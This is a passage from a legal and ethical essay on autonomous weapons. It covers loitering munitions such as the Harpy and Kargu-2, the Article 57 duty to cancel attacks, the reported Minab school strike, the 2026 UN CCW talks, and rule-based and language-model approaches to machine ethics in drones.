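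Narrow limits therefore justify only some Harpy missions. A short search over a desert or a stretch of sea, based on recent information, leaves little room for unforeseen events. A nine-hour search over a populated district leaves much more, however precise the list of frequencies. Van Diggelen and colleagues agree that the weapon is unsuitable for cities. The International Committee of the Red Cross's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) says that armies have generally used autonomous weapons against radars, missiles and warships where there are no civilians, and often under supervision. It warns that these constraints are now loosening.

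### Weapons with broader target descriptions

A radar signal is unusually good for specifying a target because few civilian objects emit anything similar. At the other extreme, van Diggelen and colleagues (2023) mention an unmanned vessel programmed to attack any contact it classifies as a threat. Its software has to make many of the decisions that a crew makes when firing a guided torpedo. Sari (2026) expects machine learning to extend autonomous targeting to more kinds of targets and places.

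A broad target description can cancel out the benefit of a short flight. Suppose a drone attacks anything its camera software classifies as a military truck, and on a busy road the software mistakes a civilian lorry for one once an hour on average. In a 30-minute flight, the chance of at least one such error is 39%, slightly more than the chance of a surprise in the nine-hour search at the constant rate. Both rates are invented, but they show how a planner who compared only flight times would wrongly think the truck-hunting drone much safer.

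The best-known real weapon of this kind is the Kargu-2, a seven-kilogram, four-rotor Turkish drone that can fly for about 30 minutes. In 2021, a United Nations panel of experts reported on its use in Libya's civil war. Forces allied with the government in Tripoli had attacked General Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops in March 2020. The panel wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down these troops and their convoys. It said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

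The panel's account does not establish that this was the first time an autonomous weapon had attacked people, although newspapers reported that it was. The account is one paragraph in a report of more than 500 pages, and Bode and Watts point out that it does not state whether the Kargu-2 was in an autonomous or a manual mode, or whether it killed anyone. The ability to attack without a data connection is also ambiguous, because it could describe a drone that flies to coordinates chosen by a soldier or one that searches for a truck and selects it. The panel's phrase "fire, forget and find" suggests the second, but the panel gives no details that would show which kind of attack it was.

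The manufacturer, STM, denied that the Kargu-2 could attack on its own. Its chief executive said an operator has to press a button before the drone can select a target and attack. However, STM had earlier advertised "both autonomous and manual modes", and it dropped the word "autonomous" from its description of the weapon after the panel's report became news. Bode and Watts think STM probably changed only the wording, not the technology. The Kargu-2 therefore probably had some ability to find targets by itself, but nobody has shown publicly that it did so in Libya.

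### Attack drones that continue without a link

Jamming gives armies a strong reason to build drones that can finish an attack alone. In a common design, an operator finds the target on a video screen and marks it, and software then keeps the drone pointed at it. The Polish Warmate, which its maker agreed to supply to Ukraine in 2017, works this way. Slijper reports that the Warmate no longer needs human control once the operator has indicated a target, although the operator can still call off the attack while the link works. By 2025, Ukrainian and Russian forces were also using this kind of guidance on small, cheap attack drones, so that a drone could complete its dive after jamming cut the link.

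Such a drone responds to a lost link very differently from the survey drone, which normally turns for home. It also differs from a Harpy because a person has seen the particular target moments before. If the link fails 20 seconds before impact, there is little time for anything to change. Even if relevant surprises occur once an hour, the chance of one in those 20 seconds is about 1 in 180. The main danger is probably that the software loses the marked vehicle behind smoke or trees and then follows a similar one.

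A drone that searches for a new target after losing its link is much harder to justify. The operator's look at the first target is no longer relevant, and the drone has become a loitering munition that relies on the target description in its software. In 2023, Bode and Watts were concerned about the use of loitering munitions in populated parts of Ukraine, where a description such as "vehicle" would fit many civilian cars.

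Calling both drones "autonomous" hides this difference. How much control people have depends on whether a person chose the particular target, how long ago, and what the software is allowed to do if it loses sight of the target. Even with the drone that gives people more control, nobody can stop it during its last seconds if an ambulance pulls up beside the target.

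## The legal duty to stop an attack when the facts change

An attacker who learns that an ambulance has stopped beside the target may have a legal duty to call off the attack. The duty comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that added to the Geneva Conventions' protection of civilians in wars between states. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the Protocol, but the main duties in Article 57 still bind them as customary law, the unwritten rules that come from what states consistently do and accept as binding.

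### What Article 57 requires

Most of Article 57 concerns decisions before an attack. Those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, meaning something the law allows them to attack. They must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimize civilian harm. Under the rule of proportionality, they must also refrain from an attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones.

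A separate paragraph applies once the decision to attack has been made. The attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military, that it has special protection (as a hospital does), or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

Any of these facts can change after launch, and so can a person's status. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) warns in a working paper that autonomous weapons aimed at people would endanger soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A soldier who was a lawful target when the weapon took off may be protected by the time it arrives.

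### Who has to notice

The paragraph on cancelling does not specify to whom the new fact must become apparent. According to the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, the duty falls mainly on those who carry out the attack. Back then they were usually people, such as a bomber crew who might see the target themselves. When a Harpy finds and attacks a radar by itself, the nearest person with any responsibility for the attack may be 200 kilometres away.

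If nobody on the attacking side sees the refugees' bus from the earlier example stop beside a radar during a Harpy's search, then on a literal reading of the duty to cancel, nothing has become apparent and nobody has broken the duty. That reading would reward commanders for not looking. The duty to verify partly corrects this, because a commander who could easily have sent a camera drone to watch the area may not have done everything feasible.

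If the crew of another aircraft sees the bus and reports it, but the commander has no radio link to the Harpy, the danger is apparent to someone who cannot act on it. The treaty's wording makes no exception for this. The Red Cross's 2005 study of customary law states a less strict duty, to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack, and here nothing is feasible. The commander still has to justify the choice of weapon. Sending one that nobody could recall is hard to defend if a Mini Harpy, which an operator can call off, would have worked. It is easier to defend if jamming would have cut any link.

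A weapon with a camera might itself detect the bus, but people would still have the legal duty to stop the attack. Detection would therefore protect the passengers only if someone had arranged beforehand for the weapon to turn away.

### Whether precautions before launch are enough

Some lawyers think an attacker can meet these duties mainly through care before launch. Gunners cannot recall a shell, yet nobody thinks they break Article 57 every time they fire one. In *Out of the Loop* (2013), Schmitt and Thurnher made the related point that people still decide how to program an autonomous weapon and when to launch it, even if no person controls a particular strike.

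The ICRC also focuses on the launch, but it expects much more of the person responsible. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, sets out its position in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). The ICRC treats every strike by an autonomous weapon as an attack that begins when the user activates the weapon. At that moment, the user must be satisfied that any strike the weapon might make will be lawful, wherever in its search area and whenever during its search it occurs. The ICRC holds that machines cannot make these legal judgments, so people must make them all in advance.

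Users who launch a nine-hour search over a populated district would need to be confident that no bus will stop beside any radar in that time, and hardly anyone could be. The ICRC therefore recommends strict limits on the targets, duration and area of autonomous weapons, and on the situations in which armies may use them. It would ban those whose effects users cannot predict and those designed to attack people, and restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as radars.

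Sari disagrees with the ICRC about the timing of verification. Sari says verification consists of gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether this kind of target is lawful, and confirming that the particular object about to be hit is of that kind. Mobile rocket launchers, for example, are lawful targets as a class, but the object a sensor detects may be an ice-cream van. Nobody can rule that out at launch if the weapon has not yet detected anything.

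Court decisions support this emphasis on the particular target. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, cites the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general convicted of crimes during the siege of Sarajevo. The appeals judges did not accept that a zone's military character justified attacks inside it, and they examined who the targets were in each incident.

Before launching a Harpy, people decide which kinds of radar are lawful targets, but the weapon selects the particular radar. The weapon therefore does part of the verification itself, after launch.

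Sari also finds a tension within the ICRC's position. The ICRC wants attackers to keep gathering information during an attack, so far as feasible. If the attack begins at activation and nobody is watching, only the machine can gather it. If people must make every legal judgment before launch, but some judgments are possible only afterwards, no autonomous weapon could be lawful. Some commentators accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not.

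Sari's argument about timing is convincing, but it does not show that a machine should handle the rest of the mission, because the law could instead require a person who is able to intervene. Amoroso and Tamburrini, who object to removing human restraint after launch, describe one purpose of human control as a fail-safe that keeps a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians. A person with a working link to the weapon could also prevent such an attack when the weapon works properly but the surroundings have changed.

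Article 57 is probably best read as requiring an attacker to have some means of intervening, if feasible, when a strike may come long after the last human check and civilians could arrive in between. If no such means is feasible, the attacker has to choose a shorter search or an emptier area, or not launch. A Harpy may search for hours, so this concern applies to it far more than to an artillery shell, which lands within a minute or two. A general duty to keep every weapon recallable would go too far, since it would outlaw the shell.

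### What a weapon could do after launch

Sari considers whether a weapon could leave the judgments that remain after launch to a person, by sending its sensor data and waiting for a decision. Sari thinks the delay would defeat the purpose of using an autonomous weapon. That is true of defence against a fast missile, but less obviously true of a weapon that has already circled for four hours. Its operator could probably spare a minute to look at a picture, although the crew might switch off the radar in that time.

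To make this judgment, software would have to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, which is widely agreed to be beyond current systems. Checking a signal against a library, however thoroughly, does not weigh one against the other.

The simplest design would break off any attack that raised a legal question the software could not handle. This is a fallback like the survey drone's return home, but it could make the weapon much less useful. If a radar stood beside an empty farmhouse, the weapon would have to recognise the farmhouse and turn away, because even damage to a civilian building has to be weighed against the advantage of the attack.

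### Directive 3000.09 and limits a weapon can detect

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires weapons to complete an engagement within the time, area and other operational limits that the commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or obtain further operator input before continuing. Of these limits, the 2012 version mentioned only time. The Pentagon does not seem to have replaced the 2023 version, which Sari still cited in August 2026.

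The rule is useful, but the weapon must be able to tell that it has left its limits. Some limits are much easier to check than others:

| Limit | What the weapon needs | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Search for no more than two hours | A clock | Rarely |
| Stay inside a marked area | Its own position | An enemy jams or fakes the satellite signal |
| Attack only one type of radar | A receiver and a signal library | Another radar sends a similar signal |
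| Attack only if no civilians are nearby | A camera and software that recognises people | People are indoors, inside vehicles or hidden by smoke |
| Attack only while the target still matters | News of the wider battle | There is no radio link |

A ceasefire is an example of the last row. If commanders agree to one an hour after launch, a weapon without a link will keep searching for radars. Its clock, position and signal library are all correct, so the rule about ending the engagement never takes effect.

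Better sensors can reduce the problem. In an invented example, a two-hour search carries a 10% chance that civilians arrive near the target. If the weapon's camera detects them four times out of five, the chance of an undetected arrival falls to 2%. A Harpy has no camera, so the chance stays at 10%. An army could therefore set the same limit on civilians for both missions but protect them much less when using the Harpy.

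Obtaining operator input also requires a communications link. Where jamming blocks that link, the weapon can follow the rule only by ending the engagement. A commander who badly wants the target destroyed may be tempted to set the limits loosely so that the weapon rarely has to stop.

### Minab: a plan reportedly out of date before launch

A weapon can stay within all its limits and still kill civilians if the plan was wrong from the start. This reportedly happened in the Iranian town of Minab during the American and Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. A strike on a school there killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

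The cause is less certain. Journalists citing American officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. These explanations are plausible and could all be true, but the Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November.

The role of AI is the most disputed part of the strike. Maven, a Palantir system that helps people find and select targets, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Without the Pentagon's findings, outsiders cannot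 tell whether Maven proposed the school as a target or whether the people who approved the strike relied on Maven.

The pace of the strikes alone does not show whether the targets were checked carefully. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but several teams can work at once, and they may have prepared many of the targets weeks earlier. Early preparation creates its own risk, because a target correctly identified months ago needs another check before the attack.

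If outdated intelligence caused the mistake, the main legal failure was in verification, before anyone launched a weapon. The duty to cancel could have saved the children only if somebody had recognised the mistake in time, so the reported warnings are very important. If one of them identified the building as a school, that fact was already apparent to somebody on the attacking side, but the strike still went ahead. An army should not escape the duty because one office knew and another gave the order. The customary rule supports this because it places the duty on each party to the conflict, which includes the whole chain of command.

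A live camera might have helped if the children were outdoors and the person watching was willing to doubt the target list. The strike on the Yemen wedding convoy suggests that the person watching will not always be willing to do so.

No public information indicates that the Minab attack used a weapon that chooses its own targets, so it is not evidence about such weapons. Sari distinguishes them from decision-support systems, which advise people but do not apply force themselves. Stricter rules for autonomous weapons might therefore do little to prevent another attack like Minab unless they also covered the software and intelligence used to compile the target list.

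### What governments agreed at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December 2025, would ban the use of autonomous weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. Under the draft, states should also limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon may make by itself, and prevent it from significantly changing its mission without a person's involvement.

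The draft is weaker on intervention. It calls on states to ensure that people can deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner" *and/or* that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "or", a weapon that blows itself up when its fuel runs out could meet this provision even if nobody could call it off during the preceding nine hours. Self-destruction also wouldn't protect the passengers on the bus if the weapon found the radar before its fuel ran out.

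According to the Lieber Institute, a later draft, from June 2026, required the weapon's critical functions to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. These qualities matter more when nobody can intervene, because the user can then rely only on a prediction. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays an anonymously sourced report that, in the last 15 hours of the talks, American and Russian diplomats removed wording about predictable and reliable operation.

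The experts adopted their final text by consensus on 4 September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), another article by Sari, quotes the text's description of these weapons as "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator. Sari points out that this description could cover parts of a network that are merely able to contribute to an autonomous attack, such as a distant sensor. Software like Maven might then fit the description when it feeds information to an autonomous weapon, but probably not when it only advises people.

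Governments almost immediately interpreted the agreed text differently. At a preparatory meeting the following week, the Dutch chair called it "a monumental result" that requires control and human judgment, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate regretted that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Turkey stated for the record that the references to control should not be read as requiring constant direct human control, according to a United Nations transcript. Under Turkey's reading, a state could accept the text and still launch a weapon that nobody can recall.

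Support for going further was broad. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 governments that accepted the experts' work as a basis for negotiations. By the review conference in Geneva in November, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. The main positions before and during the conference were these:

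| Government | What it wanted |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A legally binding protocol |
| United States | Voluntary norms in preference to immediate treaty bans |
| Russia | No new restrictions, with each state deciding how people control its weapons |
| Turkey | No binding agreement |
| United Kingdom | A new mandate that preserved the September consensus |
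| China | Further rules under the convention, through a mandate acceptable to all |

Løvold (2026) describes the final night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but the account matches JURIST's on the result. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. The proposal no longer promised a treaty, but Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the prohibitions. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

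The conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. They will decide only afterwards whether to recommend a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Article 57 remains in force, and Russia argues that such existing law is sufficient. But Sari and the ICRC, who both start from that law, disagree about whether anyone can complete the necessary checks before launch. Until governments settle the point, each army will decide for itself how long a weapon may search without a person who can stop it. Austria had warned in September that this would lead to "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

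## Software that applies written ethical rules in flight

The ICRC thinks that machines cannot make the legal judgments an attack requires, but some roboticists have written parts of these judgments as rules that an aircraft's software can apply during a mission. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor blocks a weapon release that breaks a stored rule. Louise Dennis and colleagues designed an agent that chooses the least bad of several plans for a civil aircraft. Both are forms of prior control because people write the rules before launch, but the software applies them to facts that emerge during the flight.

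### The ethical governor

In 2009, Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype "ethical governor" with money from the US Army. It is named after the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine within safe bounds. The program sits between the software that proposes an action and the controls that carry it out, and it examines only lethal actions. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, write that it is generally credited as the first machine to reason explicitly about ethics.

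Its rules are either prohibitions or obligations. Each has a description for human readers and a logical formula for the program. The formula for the ban on attacking cultural property is:

> TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

"Discriminated" means the aircraft has identified the target with enough certainty. Prohibitions from the laws of war stay in a permanent store, and changing them requires two-key permission. The rules of engagement for a particular mission go in a temporary store.

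The governor runs only after people have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it. When the control software proposes an attack, the governor takes these steps:

1. It converts sensor data, the map and the mission orders into statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone".
2. It blocks the attack if the identification of the target is too uncertain.
3. It checks every active prohibition and blocks the attack if the formula of even one is true.
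4. It checks the obligations and blocks the attack unless at least one of them calls for it.
5. It searches for the weapon and release point that would do the least civilian harm without breaking a prohibition. If even that harm is too great for the importance of the target, it blocks the attack.

In symbols, with D for a sufficiently certain identification, F for the prohibitions, O for the obligations and P for a successful search in the last step:

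> release = D ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₘ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ) ∧ P

After a block, the aircraft continues its mission and the program reports which rule stopped the attack.

Arkin's group demonstrated this in a simulator, on a scene much like the real one in Afghanistan in 2006. An armed drone on a planned route finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery, inside a "kill zone" where it may attack. For the demonstration, the control software proposes to attack every enemy it identifies. The governor generates statements that the target is a group of soldiers, identified, inside the kill zone and near a cultural landmark, but it generates none about the funeral. The statement about the landmark makes the formula above true, so the governor blocks the attack.

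In another demonstration, an enemy convoy stops between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor finds a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. It allows the attack because a table permits limited civilian harm for a target of that importance. The researchers invented the values in the table, and a real army would have to decide for itself how many civilian deaths to accept for each target.

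### An agent that ranks its plans

The governor can only allow or block an attack, but an aircraft running out of fuel has to land somewhere, even if landing at any available site would break a rule. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) presented a program for such cases, called Ethan. It uses goals, plans and beliefs, which are stored statements about the world.

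Ethan normally follows plans that programmers have checked against the Rules of the Air, the traffic rules for aircraft. It gets new plans from a separate planner only when it has no plan for the situation or its plan is not working. The planner labels each new plan with the ethical concerns that the plan might violate. People have ranked these concerns beforehand, giving more serious ones higher numbers.

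Ethan compares two plans by their most serious violations, and the plan whose violation has the lower rank wins. If the ranks are equal, the plan with fewer violations at that rank wins. If the plans are still tied, it compares the next rank down, and so on. Plans that match at every rank are equally ethical.

In the paper's low-fuel example, the planner offers three landing sites:

| Landing site | Concerns at risk, with their ranks |
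|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | Critical infrastructure (5 is the maximum; this is 4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people in it | Collision with people (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

The software rejects the field with people because it is the only site with a rank 5 violation. The other two sites tie at rank 4, and the software chooses the road because it has no rank 3 violation. Adding the ranks instead would have favored the field with people (total 7) over the field with power lines (total 10).

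The rule does not measure how badly a plan violates a concern, so a slight risk to one person gets the same label as a grave risk to fifty. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) proposes fuzzy logic for ethical rules, so that a statement such as "this harms privacy" can be partly true. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues have worked on how software might judge sequences of actions with uncertain outcomes by several conflicting moral theories.

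### What the model checker proved

Dennis and colleagues wanted evidence that a regulator could use to certify an aircraft. They used a model checker, a program that explores every possible run of another program and tests whether a stated property always holds.

In the scenario checked, another aircraft approaches head-on. Ethan turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the intruder stays on a collision course. The planner then offers three plans. Turning left breaks the turn-right rule (rank 2). Returning to base risks a collision with an aircraft (rank 4). An emergency landing carries the same risk, may also hit objects on the ground (rank 3), and breaks a height rule (rank 2). Ethan turns left, and when the intruder matches this turn too, Ethan returns to base.

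The model checker let the intruder appear or disappear at any moment, which covered every order in which the plans could succeed or fail. For each of the four concerns, it proved that if the chosen plan violates that concern, every other untried plan violates either the same concern or another at least as serious. Each proof covered 54 states of the program and took 21 to 25 seconds. Dennis and colleagues called the work preliminary and left open whether it would scale to larger programs.

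The checker proved that Ethan followed its ranking in this scenario. It did not examine whether the planner had labelled the plans correctly, and the researchers had written the planner's answers by hand. It also did not show that the list of concerns was complete.

A journal version followed in 2016. According to Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, it defines an ethical policy as a finite set of principles ranked by seriousness. The researchers added an empty field to the landing sites and checked every combination of available sites. The aircraft landed on the road only when the empty field was unavailable. This check tests the ranking as well as the program, but only in a case where people already know the right answer.

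The method is still in use. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends the same model checker partly because it examines the code the robot will actually run.

A proof cannot reveal a mistake that is in both the program and the property. In one scenario in the 2013 paper, the drone's brakes fail on a runway. The text ranks hitting a manned aircraft as the worst outcome, but the printed program lists the ranks in reverse. Under the paper's rule, that program would steer at the manned aircraft. This is probably a printing error, since the paper reports that the agent turned left into the runway lights. A model checker would catch the error if somebody wrote the property with the correct order, but not if they copied the order from the program.

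Some mistakes are harder to see because each number and rule looks reasonable on its own. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home programmed with the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. When a fire broke out at night, the home was supposed to switch on the lights and tell everyone to leave. The designers had given people's safety a value of +10 and lit lamps −1, because they use electricity. The lit lamps therefore counted as a bad effect, and because people needed the light to escape, the program ruled out the evacuation. Dennis and Fisher conclude that it is not enough for the people affected to approve the rules, because they might easily miss such a consequence.

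### The procession in both programs

The village drone would never activate Arkin's governor, because it has no weapon to release. If the drone were armed and identified the mourners as civilians, the governor would block an attack. But if it mistook them for enemy soldiers on an open road, with no cemetery nearby and no category for a funeral, no prohibition would apply. A broad obligation could then permit the attack. Arkin's demonstration included the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged", which would also cover a wedding convoy that the software had mistaken for an enemy one.

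Arkin told Robohub that the same framework could govern robots without weapons, and his group has developed a version for health care. A version for the survey drone could check every photograph. It would approve the pictures of the mourners, because its rules would include an obligation to photograph the whole route and no prohibition that mentions funerals.

Ethan would probably not evaluate the procession, because the drone's plan is working and so nothing calls the ethical planner. In the brake-failure program, one rule is that all is well unless the agent believes that the brakes have failed. This is a closed-world assumption, which treats anything the program cannot establish as false. A drone using this rule, with working brakes and no concept of a funeral, would infer that all was well.

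Even if something did call the planner, continuing, climbing, diverting, hovering and going home would all tie, because none of them would violate a listed concern. An incomplete list could be worse than an empty one: if the operator had listed only a height limit, Ethan would keep filming the mourners at close range, because climbing above the limit would count as a violation and filming them would not.

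Ethan would do better if the drone had to make an emergency landing. The planner could label the road as having people on it, and the ranking would then favour an empty field, whether or not the people were mourners. Rules about physical danger can cover many events that nobody foresaw, because a falling drone is dangerous to people whatever they are doing.

### Why no list of exceptions is complete

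Adding funerals to the list would help with this procession, but the rule "photograph everything along the route" has many other exceptions, such as an arrest, a roadside birth or a family washing at a well. The exceptions have exceptions too. The bereaved family may have hired the drone to film the funeral, or rescuers may need pictures of the road because a flood has cut off the village. No finite list states every condition under which a rule fails, a difficulty the computer scientist John McCarthy called the qualification problem.

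One cause is the way people reason about what to do. Baum and colleagues describe this reasoning as non-monotonic, which means that a new fact can cancel a justified conclusion. For example, the conclusion that a drone may photograph a road can stop being justified when someone adds that the people there are burying a child. Ordinary mathematics differs in that a theorem stays proved when axioms are added.

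Another difficulty is that thirty yes-or-no facts about a scene give more than a billion combinations. A computer can apply a rule to any one of them in an instant, but nobody can check all the answers. The right answer may also depend on a fact that the software does not represent.

Programmers can add exceptions in layers. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses "hedge clauses", each of which replaces the original response under a stated condition. If several apply, the last one takes priority. A rule for the village might read:

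> When people gather below, stop recording; unless the flight is searching for survivors, in which case keep recording; unless the people wave the drone away, in which case climb.

This is easy to read and to check. It also shows the problem, because survivors might wave to attract help.

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) replaces rigid rules with reasons that stronger reasons can override. During a flood, the villagers' privacy would remain a reason against filming, but the need to find survivors could outweigh it. This is closer to how people think, and developers don't have to write a separate clause for every conflict. The software must still store the relevant reason and detect the facts that make it apply.

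Longer lists leave fewer gaps. *REBAR* (2026) scores the ethical behaviour of a quadrotor that searches for military equipment, and breaks five principles down into 135 things an assessor can observe. That is far more detailed than Ethan's four or five concerns, but an event outside all 135 would not affect the score.

Despite their paper's title, Dennis and colleagues assumed that the designer knew every context the aircraft could enter. For unknown contexts, they suggested that the aircraft could send its general principles to a local software agent on arrival, and the agent would reply with the actions that violate them there. On the morning of a funeral, for example, a village's agent could warn that flying low along the main road would be disrespectful. This is a promising idea for civilian flights, but somebody has to tell the agent about the funeral, and the drone needs a radio link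 to the agent.

### Permission by default and prohibition by default

Since any list of rules has gaps, designers also have to decide what the software does when no rule applies. Ethan's normal flight uses permission by default, which means the machine may do anything that no rule forbids. For weapons, Arkin's governor uses prohibition by default, which means the machine may do only what a rule allows. It blocks an attack unless the target is identified and an obligation calls for the attack.

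Prohibition by default suits a weapon because "do nothing" clearly means keeping the missile on the aircraft. This protects the people below even if the software cannot tell what they are doing. It is a disadvantage when soldiers or civilians need the attack for their own protection, and it becomes less safe as the permissions become broader. An obligation to attack every enemy convoy, for example, removes much of this protection.

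For a camera drone already in the air, the meaning is much less clear:

| Device | What "do nothing" means | Result for the mourners |
|---|---|---|
| Missile | It stays on the aircraft | No attack |
| Camera | It stops recording | No new pictures, but a gap in the map |
| Aircraft | Nothing definite: hovering, climbing, landing and leaving are all actions | Depends on the action |

The camera could stay off unless a rule permits recording. But switching off the motors would drop the aircraft on the procession, so the software has to send them some command even when no rule permits any movement. The designer therefore has to permit at least one fallback in every situation, including unforeseen ones. Returning home is often a sensible choice, but people have to justify it by its likely effects, because the principle of doing nothing does not select it.

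### Sharkey's objections and Arkin's reply

In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), the roboticist Noel Sharkey argues that the governor depends on other systems for the hardest tasks. He calls it a "back-end system" that relies on information from sensors and software that nobody has yet built. It cannot itself tell a soldier from a civilian. He says better cameras would not fully solve this, because the law does not define a civilian in a way that a programmer could turn into code. Additional Protocol I defines civilians only as people who are not combatants. Sharkey adds that the governor has no method for interpreting the law in a novel situation.

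Sharkey also separates an easy problem of proportionality from a hard one. The easy problem is choosing a less harmful weapon. Software may do this by finding a bomb that would kill 50 children at a nearby school instead of 200. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all, which Sharkey thinks needs an accountable commander. Arkin's table of acceptable harm partly addresses the hard problem, but whoever fills in the table still has to solve it.

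Sharkey objects to the name of Arkin's proposed "guilt" variable, a number that rises after each perceived violation and disables the weapons at a set threshold. Sharkey compares it to a thermostat and suggests that a neutral name such as "weapons disabler" would mislead fewer people. The complaint is fair, but the name does not affect whether the mechanism works. Sharkey also claims that the governor has no inference engine, which seems too strong because the prototype included an interpreter that evaluated logical formulas.

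Both men spoke at a 2014 meeting of experts, recorded in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014). Sharkey said that war can produce a very large, "perhaps infinite", number of unanticipated circumstances, and that testing for them is not viable. Arkin described the governor as "baby-steps" and said it was far from ready for use. He proposed using such systems only in narrow, well-defined situations alongside soldiers, and he supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. In his view, the machines need only follow the laws of war better than soldiers, who sometimes kill from fear or revenge. A robot can also hold its fire when it is uncertain, because it does not need to protect itself.

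Arkin's point about holding fire is persuasive and is the best argument for prohibition by default. Narrow use also addresses part of Sharkey's objection. Robert Sparrow accepts in *Robots and respect* that restricted settings may make it much easier to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. But he objects that Arkin's comparison with soldiers relies on a controversial moral theory that judges weapons essentially by their consequences.

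The comparison also has a practical weakness. Human crews differ, so one may recognise a funeral that another would miss, but a gap in a rule list affects every aircraft that uses it. A fleet could therefore kill fewer civilians than soldiers do on average and still misjudge every funeral on an open road.

### Rules that a language model interprets

In 2009, roboticists said they could not program Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics because the laws were in English. Language models have largely removed that obstacle. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) gave models "constitutions", lists of rules in plain language, and asked them whether a robot's instructions were undesirable in a given scene.

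The Google DeepMind team also used models to write the rules. One model was given an ordinary photograph of a home or office and proposed a hazard, such as a small child beside the robot. Another added the hazard to the picture, and the software then generated instructions for the robot and rules to prevent harm. This automates part of anticipatory awareness. A survey operator could ask a current model when people might object to low flight over a village, and the answer would very probably include funerals.

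With the best constitution, the models' judgments agreed with people's in 84.3% of cases. An automatic process for amending the rules raised one constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%. On questions about drones, *UAVBench* (2025) reports a top score of 82.7% for governance, ethics and security together. Ethics and mission policy were harder than security. These scores are for 2025 models, and newer ones would probably do better.

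A model could apply "do not intrude on people in distress" to a funeral without a separate category for funerals, which is an advance over the governor and Ethan. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) gives the same reason for interest in these models, which is that nobody has to translate each norm into formal logic. But a broad rule leaves much to the model's judgment, so the operator can no longer predict the flight by reading the rules. Sermanet and colleagues found that long, specific constitutions held up better when the underlying model was adversarial or compromised. Designers also lose the kind of proof that Dennis and colleagues obtained. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts the looser norms of language-model agents with older systems, whose designers could prove that certain bad states would never occur if the agents followed the rules.

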